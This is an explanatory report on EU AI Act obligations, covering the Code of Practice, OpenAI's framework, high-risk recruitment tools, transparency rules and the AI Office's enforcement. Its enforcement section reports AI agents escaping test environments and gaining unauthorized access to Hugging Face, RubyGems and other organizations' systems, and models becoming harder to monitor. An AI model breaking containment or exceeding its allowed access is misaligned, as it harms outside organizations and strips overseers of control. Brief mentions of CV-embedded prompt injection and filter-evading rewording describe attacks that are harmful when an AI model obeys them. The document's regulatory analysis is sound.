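Suppose the company learns on a Monday that criminals used its model for a serious breach of a hospital's computer systems. It must report the incident by Saturday, or by Wednesday if the attack also causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. A final report analyzing the causes is due within 60 days of the resolution.

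These deadlines are precise, but the rules are less clear about which events a company has to report. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act*, lists the criteria for serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. The reporting period also doesn't start until the company learns that an attacker used its model, which may happen late or never.

### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. The Commission says that signatories who follow it will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways.

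The duties apply whether or not a provider follows the Code. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that follows neither the Code nor a European *harmonized standard* must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance." A harmonized standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. It carries more legal weight than the Code because a provider that meets it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, whereas following the Code is a recognized way to argue for compliance. Providers can rely on the Code for their Article 53 duties only until a harmonized standard is available.

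Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice in August 2025. On September 9, 2026, the Commission listed 21 that had signed all three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller firms, such as Pleias and LINAGORA, for which the safety chapter matters only if they build a systemic-risk model.

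xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that, as of January 2026, Meta had refused to sign the code. In September, Meta was still absent from the Commission's list of signatories, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. All four still have to comply with the Act for any general-purpose models they place on the EU market. Refusing to sign may even create more work for a company, because it has to design its own method of complying and persuade the Commission that the method is good enough.

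### Who decides how much risk is too much?

The main criticism of the Code is that it lets companies set their own limits. Two developers could each have a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon but can't help an expert invent a new one. One developer would withhold any model with the first ability, while the other would withhold only a model with the second. Both can define measurable tiers, test carefully and send complete reports, yet only the developer with the looser limit releases its model. Each also has a commercial reason to choose a limit that allows release. Latham & Watkins makes the related point that the Code gives providers some leeway in how they implement its measures.

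Defenders of the Code can reply that a company must justify its limits to a regulator. The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks from every signatory with a systemic-risk model, so it can ask the second developer why its limit is so much looser than the first one's. The Code also requires a framework to be at least "state-of-the-art," which it defines as going beyond best practice. A company whose limits are much looser than its competitors' would have trouble meeting that standard. If a company loosens its limits, it must record and explain the change.

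This reply is convincing only if the AI Office has the expertise to challenge a leading laboratory and is willing to do so. In a statement published with the Code, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world, but urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. A model can go on sale on the day its report arrives, so the AI Office may have to object to a limit after millions of people have started using the model.

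The Code could have set common limits itself, for example by forbidding the release of any model that gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Common limits would have been easier to enforce, but regulators would have had to agree on them while the science of testing was still immature, and revise them whenever the tests improved. Letting companies propose limits was a reasonable starting point in 2025. As the AI Office collects more frameworks, it will have a better basis for setting minimum limits, and the case for leaving them to companies will weaken.

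### OpenAI's framework compared with the Code

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. The document is the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only formatting changes to the framework's web page in September (*OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026).

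OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the Code closely in many respects. It covers all four named risks and sets three tiers each for cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In the last category, a model reaches the second tier if it can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. This is a good choice because the baseline does not rise as chatbots improve. A model reaches the third tier if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological one without human intervention.

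OpenAI also has a clear safety margin. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it lacked direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

But the document does not explain what happens at each tier, though the Code requires a framework to describe the safeguards that a company would need once a model reaches each one. OpenAI describes its safeguards in general terms and does not say whether, or under what conditions, it would release a model in the third tier for cyber offense. The example *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how a company could set out the required safeguards tier by tier. OpenAI's document also doesn't estimate when its models will reach higher tiers, another item on the Code's list. The version for the AI Office may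 include both, since the Code allows companies to remove sensitive details from what they publish.

Some of OpenAI's wording is also looser than the Code's. The Code lets a company skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not changed, whereas OpenAI allows itself to skip it if they have not "materially" changed. OpenAI also says it "may" seek input from outside evaluators, which the Code generally requires.

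The most serious gap concerns harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI has published no tiers. OpenAI says that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. This view has some merit, because an influence campaign can involve many accounts and conversations that no test of a single model would reveal. However, manipulation is one of the four risks the Code names, and the Code lets companies replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside those four. If the AI Office accepts OpenAI's approach, it will be excusing a signatory from an explicit commitment, and other companies could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

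## What must companies do when they build generative AI into products in the European Union?

A company that builds generative AI into a high-risk product must be able to show that the whole product meets the AI Act, including the parts it bought. For recruitment tools and most other high-risk uses, these duties start on December 2, 2027. Other rules already apply to generative products at any risk level. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video. They may not sell systems for making sexual images of real people without those people's consent.

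### Who counts as the provider

In the recruitment example, the software firm is the provider of a high-risk system because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name for a use listed in Annex III. The model's developer still has duties for the model but does not have to show that the tool ranks applicants fairly.

A company can also become the provider of a system that someone else built. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives three ways this can happen:

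- the company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

The supermarket would meet the first condition if it offered the tool to other retailers under its own brand, although a contract could still assign the compliance work to the software firm.

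The third condition is the most important for generative AI because it is so easy to meet. If the provider of an ordinary office chatbot has ruled out its use for recruitment, a manager who pastes in 200 CVs and asks for the best 20 can make the supermarket a provider, even though nobody there has written any code. Without that exclusion, the supermarket would probably be only a deployer.

### What the firm can demand from the model's developer

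The software firm cannot test everything itself, since it did not choose the model's training data and may reach the model only through the developer's servers. Article 25 therefore requires the two companies to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. Developers of open-source tools and components are exempt, except those who release general-purpose models. It is hard to see how this requirement would work for a model that anyone can download without contacting the developer.

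The European Union's AI Omnibus spelled out a second duty, which applies when a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one. The original provider must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. The Omnibus also added fines for breaching either duty. They can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

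The second duty, to cooperate, doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company therefore has reason to forbid high-risk uses, because doing so keeps its product out of the high-risk class and frees it from having to help customers who ignore the restriction. The supermarket with the office chatbot would then have to document and assess a system it cannot inspect. In practice, the rule comes close to banning this kind of improvised use, but only when the use is detected.

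The exception does not apply to the written agreement between the software firm and its supplier. But Article 25 does not force a developer to accept the firm as a customer, so a small firm will have little bargaining power. The AI Office may publish model contract terms, which could help, but they would be voluntary. The developer may also still protect its trade secrets.

### Designing and testing the tool

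Suppose the software firm plans to launch its tool in January 2028. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out the requirements for the tool itself, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes to the original text.

The firm starts with *risk management*, which continues for as long as the tool is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and test the result. For example, the tool might mark down applicants who took time off to care for children, or rank the same CV differently on different days.

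Under the *data governance* requirements, training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the firm must examine them for bias. If it fine-tunes the model on a decade of hiring decisions by managers who preferred men, the tool may learn the same preference. For systems developed without training a model, the Act applies these requirements only to the test data. It is less clear how they apply when a firm does no training of its own but uses a model that another company trained. The firm cannot check data it has never seen, so it has to rely more on its own tests.

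To test whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the firm may need to know which applicants belong to it, but EU data protection law normally restricts such sensitive data. The AI Omnibus permits its use for bias testing only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The firm must secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, so the supermarket could run its own check but does not have to.

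The firm must keep technical documentation of how it designed and tested the tool, and have it ready before the tool goes on sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The firm must also keep *logs*, which the tool generates automatically to record events during its use, so that an investigator can later reconstruct what happened to an application.

The firm must design the tool for *human oversight*, so that a person can understand its results, override them or stop the tool. It must also give employers instructions that explain the tool's abilities and limits. But a recruiter who reads only the first 50 of 5,000 ranked applications can remove a bad candidate and will never discover a good one in 3,000th place. A sensible design would also show the recruiter a random sample of low-ranked applications.

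Finally, the tool needs an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no minimum score, and accuracy would be hard to score because employers disagree about who the best applicant is. For security, the firm should test whether instructions hidden in a CV can make the language model put that applicant first. If the tool meets the cybersecurity requirements of another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, it also satisfies those of the AI Act where the two overlap.

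The firm needs a *quality management system*, meaning written procedures for design, testing, suppliers, changes and complaints, with named people responsible for them. A small company's procedures may be simpler. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* notes that the tool must also comply with EU accessibility rules, which matter to a blind applicant using a screen reader.

### Checking, registering and monitoring it

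Before selling the tool, the firm must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the tool meets all these requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a provider of a recruitment tool does this itself, without an outside organization. The same is true in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, credit scoring, policing and migration.

The exception is biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces. The provider of a biometric system may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonized standards or, where they exist, the Commission's *common specifications*. Otherwise it must use a *notified body*, an independent organization that a member state has authorized to check products. For AI in a regulated product, the provider follows the procedure in that product's law, so the maker of an AI-based medical device will often need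 a notified body too. The AI Omnibus clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself remove a manufacturer's option to self-assess. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may assess AI under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028.

Self-assessment is the weakest part of the system for a tool like this one. The firm that wants to sell the product also decides whether it passes, and no authority sees the file unless it asks to. The argument for self-assessment is that Europe does not have enough qualified bodies to examine every recruitment tool and exam-scoring program. The Commission can extend outside checks to more uses by delegated act, taking into account how well self-assessment works and how much capacity notified bodies have. It will need evidence from inspections to make that decision.

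*EU AI Act conformity assessment* describes three more steps a firm must take after passing the assessment before it can sell the tool. The firm draws up a declaration of conformity (which it keeps for ten years), adds the CE mark (digitally, for software), and registers in the EU database.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. Products built on language models will often face this problem, because developers replace their models every few months. A new model may rank the same applicants quite differently, so the firm would be unwise to treat the switch as a routine update.

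Once the tool is on sale, the firm must follow a written plan for monitoring it and fix any problems. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for such plans, only three months before the duty begins. Providers must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the tool could therefore qualify, even if no one is injured. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, notes that the proposed reporting form is separate from the one for systemic-risk models.

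### What the employer must do

The supermarket's duties as deployer are lighter. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the supermarket must follow the firm's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior assistant who is not allowed to depart from the ranking would not satisfy this rule. If the supermarket controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

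If the supermarket has reason to think the tool poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the firm and the authorities without undue delay. It must report any serious incident immediately, first to the firm and then to the authorities.

The supermarket must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If the tool also affects existing staff, for example by ranking them for promotion, the supermarket must inform them and their representatives before using it. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the decision and complain to an authority. These may be the Act's most useful rights for job seekers, because an applicant who does not know about the tool has no reason to ask how it works.

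Some deployers must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* gives the text of the rule, which covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain credit and insurance uses. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. A city council that bought the recruitment tool would therefore need an assessment, but the supermarket would not, however many applications it received, because the rule leaves out most private employers.

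The AI Office has drafted a questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The European Commission announced the draft on November 16, 2026, in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It is open for comment until January 15, 2027, and the duty to carry out the assessments starts in December 2027. Deployers will have to send the results to the authorities and update them when circumstances change. They may reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires.

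In April 2025, ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to consult the public on the questionnaire and to publish guidance with it. The Commission has held the consultation and drafted an explanatory notice to serve as guidance. ENNHRI also wanted the people who fill in the questionnaire to have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. This is sensible because a council's IT department could easily complete the whole questionnaire without recognizing indirect discrimination.

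### Chatbots, deepfakes and marked content

Since August 2, 2026, the Act's transparency rules have applied whether or not a system is high-risk. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* summarizes how the rules divide duties between providers and deployers.

Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on generated or manipulated text, images, audio and video, so that software can detect where the content came from. A mark might be information attached to a file or a pattern hidden in the content.

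Deployers must disclose *deepfakes*, which are artificial images, audio or video of people, places or events that someone could take for genuine. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Deployers that use AI to recognize people's emotions or to sort people into categories by their physical features must tell those people.

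In the recruitment example, if the tool writes feedback to rejected applicants, these rules also require the text to carry a machine-readable mark, which the model's developer may already have built in. If the supermarket greets applicants with an artificial video of its chief executive, it must disclose that the video is artificial.

Systems that were already on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2, 2026 to add the marks. The extension did not apply to the other transparency rules. A pattern hidden in an image can survive some editing, but rewriting a generated paragraph may remove its mark entirely. The Commission can recognize a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to comply, or impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

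### The ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material

Cooley points out that the ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, applies to systems already on sale as well as new ones. It is harder to apply to general image generators, whose providers never meant them to make the prohibited material, than to systems intended to make it.

The test for these generators is whether the prohibited output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. If it is, the provider needs adequate safeguards, which must reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

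Suppose an image editor undresses the person in a photograph whenever a user asks it to. The output is plainly foreseeable and reproducible, so the provider needs safeguards. If the provider adds a filter and users share a reworded request that gets past it, the provider has to respond to that too, because changing the wording is not a technical modification. Downloading an open model and retraining it on pornography probably is a significant technical modification. The original developer would then not be responsible for the result under this test, but anyone who offered the retrained version as an undressing app would be.

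The recitals of the AI Omnibus suggest safeguards, including removing harmful training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abusive users. Under the recitals, a provider's measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The binding text is stricter, since it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. A court may have to decide how often a safeguard can fail and still be reliable.

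The definition of intimate material covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, and of sexually explicit activity. It excludes cartoonish images. It also excludes a fake picture of a colleague in underwear if her intimate parts are covered and she is not engaged in sexual activity, though other laws may protect her. Consent must be explicit and specific to the image, and a system intended to make intimate images needs a way to collect and prove it.

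Deployers do not violate the rules if they produce prohibited output by accident or use a poorly protected generator for a lawful purpose. The rules on child sexual abuse material also allow police work and testing of a system's safeguards.

### The new timetable

Before the AI Omnibus, the high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026 for Annex III uses and on August 2, 2027 for regulated products. The current dates are as follows.

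| High-risk systems | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date above | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

Machinery follows a separate path. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028.

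The rules are generous to existing systems. If the software firm sells the first copy of its tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version indefinitely without a conformity assessment. The exemption covers *operators*, a term that includes deployers, so on its wording the supermarket would not have to tell applicants about the tool either. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid redesigning their products. Competition may push them to redesign anyway, because a recruitment tool with a two-year-old language model will be hard to sell. A public employer gains less from the exemption, since its tool must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes it.

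### Was the delay justified?

The main reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data, and standards are supposed to turn these phrases into tests companies can run. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February 2026 that the draft standard for quality management had failed to win the required level of approval. The AI Omnibus also cites the late appointment of national authorities.

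Industry groups and some member states argued that companies could not be sure how to show they complied, according to Cooley. The software firm might spend heavily on one method of measuring bias, then find that the standard requires another. A small company may decide not to launch rather than risk paying for the work twice, which a large company can afford.

The case against the delay is that it hurts the people the rules are meant to protect. Job applicants must wait another 16 months for the right to know that a high-risk system is helping to judge them, while employers are adopting these tools quickly. Before the Commission proposed the delay, ENNHRI had argued that rights assessments should mainly aim to prevent violations. An assessment in 2028 would come too late to help someone whom a faulty system rejected in 2026. FRA had also urged close monitoring of the exemption that lets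 providers classify their own systems as low-risk, and that monitoring must now wait too.

The case for delaying the rules until technical standards are ready is strongest for biometric systems, because without standards their providers must use a notified body. It is weaker for recruitment systems, whose providers assess themselves either way and may show compliance by other means. It hardly applies to employers, who don't need a technical standard to tell applicants that they use AI or to put a trained person in charge of checking the results. Legislators could have kept employers' duties on the original schedule and delayed only the technical ones.

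They did at least choose fixed dates, which do not move if the standards are late again. But late standards would leave companies with the same uncertainty in December 2027, and with a precedent for asking for more time.

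## How does the European Union enforce its rules, and what has it done so far?

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems. The AI Office gained its powers over model providers on August 2, 2026. So far it has relied on the mildest of them, the *request for information*, a formal demand that a company hand over documents or answer questions. It has put its hardest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, because AI agents from both companies left their test environments in 2026 and got into other organizations' computer systems.

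### Who enforces what

Only the Commission can enforce the duties of model providers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the European Union's AI Omnibus has also made the AI Office solely responsible, since August 2, for every system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. The AI Office also has sole responsibility for any AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

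The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT. A national authority supervises the recruitment tool, because the software firm built it on another company's model. If the model's developer launched its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise the developer, but a national authority would still supervise the supermarket that used the tool.

National authorities still supervise some systems even when the same company made both the system and its model. These include AI in medical devices and other regulated products, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, as well as certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide.

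This division is sensible because investigating ChatGPT properly requires investigating the model inside it. But it can slow down national authorities, which may be the first to hear of a problem. An authority that suspects a company that the AI Office supervises has to refer the case. The AI Office then has up to four months to reply that it will act or explain why not, which is enough time for a leading developer to release a new model.

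Many countries were also slow to set up their side of the system. Each had to name a single point of contact by August 2, 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission of one, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in the Yicai article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). This is only a rough guide, since a country may have inspectors at work before it completes the paperwork. The delay already matters because the ban on undressing apps is in force, and national authorities must enforce it against any app built on someone else's open model.

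The AI Office is small for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 in the safety unit. A recital of the AI Omnibus urges the Commission to provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but recitals are not binding, and the funding depends on the EU budget. The AI Office can bring in outside experts for a particular evaluation, but they probably could not replace permanent staff who follow each developer all year.

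### From a request to a recall

If the AI Office suspects that a developer did not properly test a model for cyber offense, it can demand the test results and other documents under Article 91 of the Act. A company can be punished just for refusing, wherever it has its headquarters, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can demand access through the developer interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

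Under Article 93, the AI Office can then ask the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests," but a company that ignores one can be fined. The AI Office may first hold talks with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding.

Withdrawing a model may do little against a company that has several, though it looks like the harshest of these measures. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who points out that a provider can say it has shut down one model and moved to another. Requiring better safeguards could achieve more if the company has to keep them for its next model.

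The AI Office has stronger powers over the AI systems it supervises than over the models they are built on. Under the AI Omnibus, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if the company resists. They can also impose a penalty for each day a company fails to comply, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The Act's articles on models provide for neither inspections nor daily penalties. The AI Office could therefore search OpenAI's premises in the EU in a case about ChatGPT, but not in a case about the underlying model alone.

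### Fines and complaints

The maximum fine depends on the breach and on the company's worldwide annual turnover. The last column shows the maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

| Breach | Maximum fine | With €10 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice, such as selling an undressing app | €35 million or 7% | €700 million |
| Most other breaches of the rules for systems | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
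| False or misleading information about a system | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million |
| Any breach by a model provider, including refusing information or access | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |

The limit is normally the higher of the two amounts. For fines concerning systems, it is the lower amount for small and medium-sized companies. The AI Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger companies, except when they break a prohibition. Small developers of general-purpose models do not get the lower limit, so one with a turnover of €20 million could in theory face a €15 million fine. However, the fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must take into account any commitments the developer made under the Code.

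The AI Office does not have to find every breach by itself. 高 describes three channels that the Commission has opened:

- Anyone can complain about a suspected breach that falls under the AI Office's sole responsibility.
- A company that builds on someone else's model can complain that the model's provider is not meeting its duties. The software firm could use this channel if the developer withheld the information it needs.
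- People who work with AI providers can report breaches confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

The whistleblower tool may prove the most valuable, because many of the duties concern tests and security measures that only insiders can see.

### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers for the first time in the last week of August 2026, when it sent requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The developers had to explain how they stop people, or AI itself, from stealing a model. The AI Office also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.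 Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

The Commission sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered its informal questions. Euractiv had found earlier that many developers published only sketchy summaries or none.

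The copyright requests have attracted less attention than the safety ones, but they could lead to a fine sooner because violations are easier to prove. The AI Office can readily check whether a developer has published a summary, but to prove that a developer failed to assess a systemic risk, it must examine the developer's tests and judge their quality. The main complication is that older models have until August 2027 to comply.

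### The agent incidents and the missing report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. On September 18 Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies in a cybersecurity test.

In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a public software registry. The incident became public only in September, when independent security researchers described it. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems closed new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its agents had sought internet access only for harmless tasks and to gather public information.

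OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had not reported the RubyGems incident. Nor had it reported one involving a German-language website. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident appears to be the most serious of its known incidents.

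It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay." The duty has applied since August 2025, although the AI Office could not enforce it in May 2026. The Act does not say precisely how serious an incident of this kind has to be to require a report. The Code's five-day deadline covers only serious cybersecurity breaches and runs from when the company learns of its model's role. Any case over RubyGems would therefore depend on how much harm the agents did and when OpenAI found out.

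The next incident could be even harder to classify. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that companies may not have to report future incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026) complain more broadly in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

They have a point, because an agent that enters another company's systems shows that its developer cannot contain it, even if it does no damage. The AI Office needs to know that before a more harmful case occurs. The Commission could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to an outside system, whatever the damage, which would leave companies less to interpret. It has at least removed one reason for companies to stay silent, since filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act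 legal.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 9, 2026, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The same day, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the AI Office had asked, among other security questions, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

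In November, months after the first disclosures, the Commission asked the two companies more questions, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It still wanted to know how many incidents there had been, as well as where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

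On December 4 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission was more cautious, saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, it had announced no formal proceedings against either company.

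### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

If the Commission opens formal investigations, the companies' best defense may be that the Act does not cover the two incidents because both occurred during testing. Several lawyers doubt that the Act applies at that stage.

They can make good arguments from the Act's wording. Article 2, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union." The same article exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale. He sees no clear consensus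 on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions," which the Act uses to mean planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. A test that was supposed to stay inside a closed environment does not fit that phrase well, even if the agent reached the real world by getting into another company's servers.

The Commission takes a much broader view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." Article 55 supports this reading, because it requires providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model can also arise well before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk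 during internal research.

One possible compromise between the two readings would require a company that puts a model on the market to show that it had managed the risks of developing it, including the risk that an agent would escape during testing. A purely experimental model that never goes on sale would stay outside the Act. This would give the word "development" in Article 55 some meaning without making the research exemption pointless. It would also leave a serious gap, because an experimental model can break into a hospital's computers as easily as a commercial one.

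The strength of the Commission's case may depend largely on which models were involved. The exemption covers testing before a model's release, so it is a much weaker defense if the model was already on sale in the EU. Stan reported in July that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach was the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, the Commission would have a fairly strong case over that model and a weaker one over the other.

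The Commission's reading is the better one for models that companies later release, but it probably goes too far for models they never release. The Court of Justice could take years to settle the question. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable. The AI Office could check whether they kept these commitments, as Pandit recommends. But the Code cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not cover.

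Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, the available measures are poorly suited to these incidents. Withdrawing a model from the market has no effect on one that is still in the laboratory. Requiring the company to change how it runs its tests would be a better remedy. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the company has fixed the safety problems.

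### Are requests for information enough?

Risto Uuk calls the requests a necessary first step but says they are not enough to enforce the Act. He leads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. An open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asks the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary, the letter also objects that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example by verifying how much compute a company used and whether its test results are correct.

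When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, agrees that the legal powers exist but told Soares that the AI Office lacks the political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them immediately.

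The slow start has a reasonable explanation. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, and one of the main grounds for evaluating a model under the Act is that the documents were insufficient, so the Office has reason to request documents first. A fine based on weak evidence could also fail in court and make the next case harder. But this explanation becomes less convincing with each round of questions. By December the Office had received voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, found them insufficient, sent formal requests and followed up with more. If the latest answers are also inadequate, it would be hard to justify sending another request.

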